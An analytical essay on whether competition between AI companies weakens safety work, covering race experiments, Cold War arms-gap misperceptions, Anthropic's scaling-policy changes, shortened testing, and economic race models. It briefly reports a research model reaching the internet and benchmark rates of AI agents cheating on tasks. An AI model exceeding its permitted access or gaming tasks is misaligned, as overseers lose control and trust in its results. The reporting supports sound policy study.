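Professional weightlifters appear to take more risk when they are a few places behind than when they are leading or far behind. They announce each weight before attempting it, so researchers can measure the risk they meant to take separately from whether they succeeded. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 athletes at major championships between 1990 and 2006. Falling from first place to sixth raised the weight an athlete announced by 1.8 kg, about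 half the usual increase between attempts. Below sixth place the extra risk shrank, and below 17th the risk athletes took was indistinguishable from the leader's.

Genakos and Pagliero's study is stronger evidence about the effect of position than the AI race game, because rankings change a lot during a competition and they could compare the same athlete at different ranks. Their finding also agrees with the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which competitors slightly behind have the most to gain from a shortcut. But unlike a failed lift, a failed AI system could harm many people other than the competitor who took the risk.

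Patent-race experiments measure effort instead of risk, and most find that players who are behind try less hard. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, 94 people played 470 races to accumulate 16 points of knowledge, choosing to invest 0, 1 or 2 in each round. Theory predicted that a player two or more points behind would quit and that the leader would then reduce their effort.

In the shorter races, tied players invested 1.76 on average, leaders 1.54 and followers 0.96. Both leaders and followers therefore kept investing, although some followers were only one point behind and had good reason to continue. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time, so much of the followers' money was wasted.

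Other experiments have had more mixed results. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and that followers kept competing as the gap widened. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018), Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues reduced the profit that firms at the same level could earn, which made getting ahead more valuable. Firms that were level then invested more, while laggards invested less, especially when little time remained. Theory doesn't settle the matter. Thompson and Kuhn point out that individual models of patent races make clear predictions, but that these differ greatly from one model to another.

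The studies of risk and the studies of effort may be compatible. An AI company that has fallen well behind could spend less on research and still take more risk by testing less before release. None of the patent-race experiments gave players a way to take that kind of risk, because investing more cost them money but endangered nobody.

### The German atomic bomb

These players could all see the score, but governments in the 1940s and 1950s had to guess how far along their rivals were. American officials repeatedly overestimated how close a rival was.

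German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and many Allied scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In June 1942, the American physicist Arthur Compton warned in a memo that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no intelligence about the German program. Compton reasoned from American progress and assumed that the Germans were equally clever. The more feasible a bomb looked to the Americans, the more they feared that Germany already had a head start. The memo also served Compton's aim of speeding up the American program.

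Germany had in fact fallen behind. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, a miscalculation in January 1941 led German researchers to rule out graphite for their reactors, which left them dependent on scarce heavy water. American scientists had begun to keep their results secret, so the Germans couldn't find the mistake by reading journals. In 1942, as the United States moved from research to production, German officials decided that a bomb would take too much effort. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, its scientists still had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, as the Americans had in December 1942.

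Better information about the German bomb effort did little to slow the American one. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the Germans were making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that the Allies could not accept this as final while any definite possibility of a German bomb remained. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, investigators in Strasbourg found documents showing that Germany had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos because the race was over. The United States finished its bombs and used them on Japan, which had no serious bomb program.

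Fear of Germany was a good reason to start the American atomic bomb project in 1939, when nobody could know how far the Germans would get, but it does not explain the last year of work well. By then the project had another purpose, and, as Wellerstein argues, the remaining doubt about Germany was convenient for Groves.

American intelligence later made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, almost four years earlier than American experts had expected, according to Houghton. A government that always discounted warnings about its rivals would also sometimes be wrong.

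### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s, American officials believed the Soviet Union was building long-range bombers faster than the United States. A Soviet air show in July 1955 added to the alarm. According to a well-known account, ten bombers flew past, circled back out of sight and returned with eight more, so observers counted 28. Some Western analysts expected the Soviet Union to have as many as 800 by 1960.

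American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and found far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied. The Soviet Union still had fewer than 200 heavy bombers in the early 1960s. Congress had meanwhile added more than $900 million to the Air Force's budget, and the United States went on to build 744 B-52s. The scare explains only part of that fleet, because the B-52 was already in production and the Air Force wanted more anyway.

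Khrushchev's boasts helped create the American belief in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In February 1961 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no gap. That September, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. The American buildup continued, partly because factories, budgets and campaign promises were already in place and few politicians wanted to give up a lead.

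Belief in these gaps put pressure on the United States, which was actually ahead, but the Soviet Union also reacted to being behind. In October 1961, an American official publicly described the size of the American nuclear advantage, and the following year Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. Historians still disagree about how much he wanted to protect Cuba and how much he wanted to offset the American lead. If the second motive mattered, disclosing that lead helped bring about one of the most dangerous decisions of the Cold War.

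The political scientist Charles Glaser calls a buildup "suboptimal arming" when it poorly matches the threats a country faces. Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, apply the idea to claims about new technologies and warn that fears of falling behind can be "overblown and costly". The nuclear cases support them, but people remember false alarms partly because they were false, so a fair count would also include the rivals that governments were right to fear.

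### DeepSeek's R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on 30 competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%, a difference of about a fifth of one problem. Reports spread that DeepSeek had trained its model for less than $6 million. On January 27, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss by any American company.

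The signal was partly sound. R1 was close to o1 on mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it and check. But the cost figure was misleading because it covered only the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and left out earlier research and experiments. R1 also matched only what OpenAI had released, and in December OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, that was not yet on sale. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older. He was not a neutral judge, since he headed a rival company and was arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China.

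Sam Altman called R1 impressive and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI had promised o3-mini for around the end of January before the panic began, so its release on January 31 is weak evidence of a rushed launch. A week later, OpenAI began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, which R1 already displayed in full. This looks more like a direct reaction, although it changed a product feature and not the pace of research. The large American technology companies did not make the cuts in chip spending that investors had feared. Within two weeks, Google announced plans to invest about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, though both had been expanding their investment before R1.

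### OpenAI's "code red"

In early December 2025, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT quickly. The Information and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI would postpone work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse.

Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier, and it ranked first on both Arena's leaderboard and Artificial Analysis's index, so the evidence that Google had caught up was better than a single company's claims. The evidence that OpenAI was losing customers was weaker. Google reported 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app, up from 450 million in July, while OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT. Monthly counts include people who use an app only once a month, and weekly counts leave out most of them, so OpenAI's lead was larger than the gap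 between these two figures.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran its products, said the extra resources had helped but weren't why the model came out that week. That is plausible, because a company can't train a frontier model from scratch in ten days, though it can choose when to stop testing and polishing one. Altman said soon afterward that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared. OpenAI delayed advertising only briefly, announcing its first tests in mid-January.

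The best-documented effect of the code red is therefore a change in what people worked on. The postponed projects were commercial, and the public accounts of the memo do not show that OpenAI took staff from safety research. (The next section examines changes to safety policies.)

### Do leaders feel the same pressure?

Leaders in Kassab and Xie's experiment relaxed less than theory predicted, but they tried less hard than players who were level. Among the weightlifters, the same lifter was at least 10% more likely to succeed with a given weight when in sixth place than when in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to leaders' nerves.

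AI companies seldom know their rank as clearly as a weightlifter does, and a company can lead on one measure while trailing on another. OpenAI had the most popular chatbot when it declared its code red. Google had declared a code red in December 2022, a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, even though it dominated web search and had a capable chatbot that it had not released. When Google announced its public chatbot, Bard, the following February, an advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about a space telescope. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

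Contested measures may therefore spread the pressure of being behind to companies that are ahead. If managers respond to whichever measure looks worst, several companies can believe they are behind at the same time, which could not happen in a race with one visible score. This is an inference from a few episodes, and journalists are more likely to hear about an emergency memo than about managers who looked at a rival's new model and changed nothing. The term "code red" can also exaggerate how alarmed a company is. Altman later described code reds as fairly frequent and low-stakes, and said that OpenAI had also had one over DeepSeek.

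## Has competition reduced safety work at AI companies?

Competition has weakened at least one important safety promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, citing the likely behavior of rivals as one reason. It is much harder to tell whether competition has led companies to do less safety work. They publish little about how long they test models or what they spend on safety, and in 2026 several delayed or withheld models to their own disadvantage.

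### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy named thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and matched them with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pausing if a model was about to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

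Anthropic's commitment always had an exception for the behavior of rivals, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) traces through the policy's versions. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it applied if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but said it would also press the US government for regulation.

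Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the commitment to pause. It separates the safeguards that Anthropic will maintain whatever others do from more demanding ones that it recommends for the whole industry. Protecting model weights against hackers working for governments moved into the second group. Williams and Freund write that the old policy started from a high level of protection that Anthropic could lower if rivals did less, while the new one starts from a lower level that Anthropic will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

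### Rivals, and tests that settle nothing

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) cites competition as the reason for the policy change. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet. Anthropic was therefore responding to competition it expected, not to the actions of a particular rival.

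In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, government action on safety had been slow. Second, a single company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards, since the research organization RAND had called its highest security level "currently not possible". Third, there was a "zone of ambiguity" in the tests. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended.

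Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next capability thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the matching safeguards ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore be extremely damaging to the company, and the tests for deciding whether one had were unclear. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls because of this pressure.

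On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like", which left plenty of room for competitive pressure to matter. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy merged that threshold into the next one up. The timing looks less suspicious given that Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, and that Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it judged the model to be below the threshold.

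Karnofsky also says the main purpose of the rewrite was to fix flaws in the policy's design. Competition was therefore one reason among several, but the worst flaw he describes depends on it, because a pause would do a company far less damage if its rivals paused too. He doubts they would, because he thinks some companies close behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

### A promise that people had relied on

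Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep the commitment, but argues that it broke a promise people had relied on. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had once scolded a critic of the first policy, replying that its conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of Anthropic, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. He also calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it.

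Mowshowitz also makes a more practical objection. Under the old exception, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a rival was passing a threshold. Now Anthropic can be the first to pass one. He expects this to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Williams and Freund have a similar worry, since 11 other companies have adopted such frameworks and many modeled theirs on Anthropic's. But they came to see the change more favorably, particularly because the Risk Reports and the Roadmap make Anthropic more open about its risks and plans. They were less worried than others about the loss of the commitment, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They add that invoking the old exception would have given Anthropic a reason to understate its own contribution to the danger.

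This dispute is mostly about trust. Williams and Freund found no existing safeguard that Anthropic had lowered, and the company has met some of its new goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), on October 6 it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic itself set that goal and judged that it had met it.

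### What Anthropic must know about its rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains promises that depend on other companies, in an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". The policy took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) listed it as current on December 2.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Rivals' unreleased models and their plans |
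| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can | Who those competitors are and how well their safeguards work |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | How well the safeguard works and what it cost the rival |

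Only the first two promises could require a delay, and they apply only when Anthropic has strong or clear evidence about its rivals. Such evidence will be rare because each company knows little about what the others keep in-house. The second promise is especially demanding because it covers every relevant competitor, and, as with an agreement to stop, each additional rival makes it harder to be sure of them all. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

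The two promises to delay also don't cover what may be the most likely case, in which several companies reach this level at about the same time and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic states only an intent to "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. If it goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

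It is hard to determine whether a model is "highly capable". A model counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have on the earlier trend. Comparing lengths of time avoids some of the problem that a gap can look different in points than in hours, but someone still has to choose the measure and extend the old trend. Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

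### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Since April 2025, OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists four conditions. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

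OpenAI's clause requires less knowledge of rivals' secrets than Anthropic's appendix, because releases are public and outsiders can test the released models. Evidence about a rival lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards but obliges Anthropic to do more. If neither company can learn much about its rivals, OpenAI's safeguards stay as they are and Anthropic's promises to delay have no effect.

Google DeepMind added a broader caveat to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, without any of OpenAI's four conditions. It wrote that some safeguards do society much less good unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

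These clauses are good evidence that companies think about competitors when they write safety rules, but not that any company has used the clauses to lower a safeguard.

### Shorter tests and late documents

The best-known claim that competition reduced safety work concerns OpenAI's testing. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, and that some testers had less than a week for o3. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

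Both accounts may be true. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the framework published that month relied more on automated evaluations to speed up product development. Automation can fit more testing into a week, so calendar time overstates how much testing declined. Calendar time still matters for anything that people discover by working with a model for a long time. GPT-4 is also a generous baseline for testing time, since OpenAI was well ahead of its rivals when it tested that model. The decline since then is consistent with competition having shortened the tests, but over the same period OpenAI also learned a lot about testing and began to release models much more often.

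In 2024, the *Washington Post* reported a clearer case, in which OpenAI squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The fixed launch date shows commercial pressure, but not necessarily fear of a particular rival.

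Anthropic has faced similar pressure. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people create biological weapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Anthropic was rushing to keep up with its competitors at the time. It released the model that month under its ordinary safeguards because it had concluded from its tests that the model was below the threshold for stricter ones. It activated the stricter safeguards in May, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out the danger.

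Some safety documents also came out late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes a model's tests and risks, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without such a document, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. A rushed launch could explain all three cases, but so could a belief that the documents weren't important. The first two cases also show how loose definitions help a company that wants to release quickly, because Google and OpenAI decided for themselves what counted as "experimental" or "frontier".

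### No usable figures on spending

Nobody can check these reports against comparable figures, because the leading companies don't publish them for testing hours, safety staff or safety budgets. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, without saying what fraction. OpenAI was more specific in 2023, when it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that year that the team had never received that share.

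A company's published safety budget might not show whether competition has reduced its safety work. Suppose a company raises safety spending from $100 million to $500 million while its total research spending grows from $1 billion to $10 billion. Its safety spending has quintupled, but safety's share of research spending has fallen from 10% to 5%. Which figure matters more depends on whether the necessary safety work grows with the number of models or with their power. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, but version 3.4 contains no such commitment.

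### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Coxon said people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Responding from Anthropic, Hubinger agreed that the danger was real and put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10%, but judged the company's current models to be low-risk.

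David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, published by Digital Market Reports that month.

Robinson's view carries weight because that job involved describing the company's tests to the public. But a resignation can't show how much safety work a company would do with fewer rivals. The people most worried about a company are also the most likely to leave it, and the public hears less from those who stay because they think the work is going well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several safety researchers broke with Anthropic because they thought it was pushing the whole industry toward AI that improves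 itself. That complaint isn't about neglected tests, and a company could deserve it even if it did more safety work than any rival.

### Companies that slowed down anyway

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to Axios. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since changed its procedures, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and the company reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

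The second pause lasted 11 days and followed an incident that OpenAI could hardly ignore. It shows that competition didn't prevent a response to an obvious failure. It is weaker evidence about whether competition delays precautions against dangers that haven't yet appeared, because those precautions are easier to put off.

Anthropic's delay is a better test in that respect. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted this. The delay was meant to protect the weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing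 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

A six-week delay is significant because it uses up nearly half of a three-month lead, and Amodei noted that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Nolan, Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from model development to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. These are probably the most concrete figures on safety staffing that any leading company gave in 2026, but without team sizes they don't show what share of the work is now about safety.

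Other motives may have contributed to the delay. Stolen weights would hurt Anthropic commercially, and critics had been attacking the company for months. It had also just raised a record sum on the stock market, so it could afford to wait. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors didn't see the delay as a serious loss, because rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the same weekend.

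Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models that are significantly more powerful. Anthropic's own wait is therefore between a sixth and a quarter of the delay it would accept if every rival had to wait too. The gap is a rough indication of how much competition reduces caution, though Anthropic describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and might have started with a short wait anyway.

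In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition can improve safety as well as harm it. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but says recruits, customers and the press reward responsible companies, so rivals copy their practices. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that a company racing for the lead to set an example also encourages others to race. Job candidates may also praise a company's safety practices because they want to fit in, which would make those practices seem more important in recruiting than they are.

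Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is a mixed case. In April 2026, the company released the model only to selected defenders. On June 9, it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales, but the restricted release also advertised how capable the model was and did not require the company to slow its research.

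### A lower score on purpose

Moonshot accepted a lower test score to make its model safer. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have reported.

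Moonshot's acceptance of a lower score on a hacking test is a counterexample to the idea that companies will always take the higher score. But Moonshot gave up little, because Kimi K3.1 Pro still became the leading open-weight model on a general index, which customers choosing a model are more likely to check than a hacking test. And because Moonshot published the weights, someone with enough skill and computing power could try to train the missing ability back in.

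*Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, compares models' behavior directly by measuring how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

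These companies compete in the same market but got different results, so competition doesn't push them all to the same low standard. The two Google models' results differ almost eightfold, so the developer explains only part of the result. A model's size, age and price may matter as much. Cheating is also only one kind of failure. OpenAI's flagship did best on this test less than three months after OpenAI had to pause because a research model reached the internet.

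### Grading the evidence

The table below grades each piece of evidence by how well it separates competition from other causes. The last column describes the role of unclear measurement only where that role is known.

| Evidence | How well it isolates competition | Part played by unclear measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment | Fairly well, since the company names rivals as a reason, along with politics and design flaws | Large, because tests couldn't show whether models had crossed thresholds |
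| Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Well for the wording of policies, not at all for conduct | None documented |
| Shorter testing at OpenAI | Moderately, since insiders blamed competition but automation also saved time | None documented |
| Late or missing safety documents | Poorly | Some, because "frontier" and "experimental" had no fixed meaning |
| Resignations | Poorly | None documented |
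| OpenAI's training pauses | Poorly, since an incident led to the second one | None documented |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Moderately, as a case of caution despite competition | None documented |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | Poorly, because it was also good publicity | None documented |
| Moonshot's lower score | Moderately, though the sacrifice was small | None documented |
| Gray Swan's cheating rates | Poorly, because the models differ in many other ways | None documented |

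In the Anthropic case, the company was uncertain about how dangerous its own models were, and nobody has documented a company cutting a particular safety test because it misjudged a rival's position from a misleading benchmark. Uncertainty about danger can also make a company more careful. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out a biological risk, and OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Both companies had to show that a model was safe enough, so they were more cautious when results were unclear. Anthropic's promises about competitors require it to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, so it can continue when it is unsure about them.

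## Would developers race just as hard if progress were easy to measure?

Developers could race hard even if each knew exactly how far its rivals had got. In several economic models, a large prize and a few competitors are enough to cause a race even when everyone knows who is ahead. Most of these models leave out poor measurement, so they are less useful for working out how much it adds to competitive pressure.

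### A race with nothing to misjudge

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three equal companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any of the companies destroys what all three stand to gain. Otherwise, each ends the period with a valuable business, and one also wins a prize, commercial leadership. A head start improves a company's odds of winning the prize. With a year's lead over two level rivals, a company wins it 55% of the time.

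Slowing down gives safety research more time, which in Gan's main scenario lowers the total hazard. A company accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough hazard to clear a hurdle:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the rate at which delayed profits lose value, κ is the strength of the contest (how much a month's head start improves the odds), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. A hurdle of 1% means the month has to lower the cumulative hazard by 0.01.

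If one rule bound all three companies, the hurdle would be *r*, or 0.25%, because no company would lose the prize through a joint delay. A company that chooses alone keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner but counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, which triples the hurdle to 0.75%. The danger of losing the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3%, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

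| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts all the hazard it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan estimates how much of the extra risk comes from the contest by removing the two causes one at a time, in both orders. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, and removing it second closes 39%, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the hazard it adds gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize.

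All these figures depend on inputs Gan assumed. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the contest's strength so that the companies would choose to spend 50% of their computing power on research. Gan therefore attributes to the contest whatever speed the other causes can't explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's average share drops to 44%.

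If the risk of catastrophe is below about 12%, the model can explain companies racing that fast without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, which would put the model in this range. Gan reasonably argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these estimates, which cover every possible future. The common rule is also extreme, since it nearly stops capability research. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the best version would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

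The companies in this model can calculate one another's arrival dates exactly, and they still finish in 18 months instead of 69. Measurement could still matter because it could affect the strength of the contest. If customers and investors can't tell which company is ahead, a real head start wins less of the prize. In Gan's calculations, halving the contest's strength cuts research's share of computing power from 50% to 8% and lengthens the takeoff to 29 months. Doubling it raises that share to 95%, the maximum, and shortens the takeoff to less than 15 months. So even if the prize is the main cause of the race, the quality of measurement could have a large effect on its speed.

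### Publishing every finding at once

Gan finds that the race would disappear if every company published its capability findings immediately. All three would then work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead and moving faster would no longer improve any company's odds. Each company's research would also advance all three, so each company would weigh the whole hazard against the whole benefit. The companies would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them.

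A perfect leaderboard would only show a company how far ahead its rival was, whereas full publication removes the lead.

Gan gives three reasons why real openness falls short: companies publish late, they keep some research private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Even a short delay in publishing restores part of the contest. At the contest strength Gan uses, a three-month head start raises a company's odds against an otherwise equal rival by 25%. Publishing an AI model's weights falls further short, because others can run the model but don't learn how its developer trained it. The result also assumes that companies publish, although a company that withheld one important finding would gain an advantage over the rest.

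### More companies and earlier releases

Adding competitors can speed up a race even when the industry's total resources stay the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, they put a larger share of it into speed, which raises the chance that AGI ends in disaster. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each company expects AGI to do it more harm than good.

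Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. A company would suffer from a catastrophe even if it hadn't taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster in which every company loses 20 units, and otherwise earns its developer 10. The expected result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 for the company that builds it and −0.4 × 20 = −8 for a company whose rival does. Joining the race with an even chance of winning gives −5 on average, which is better than staying out and getting −8, so the company joins, although it would prefer that nobody built AGI. This calculation assumes that one more competitor doesn't raise the risk, and it doesn't depend on who is currently ahead.

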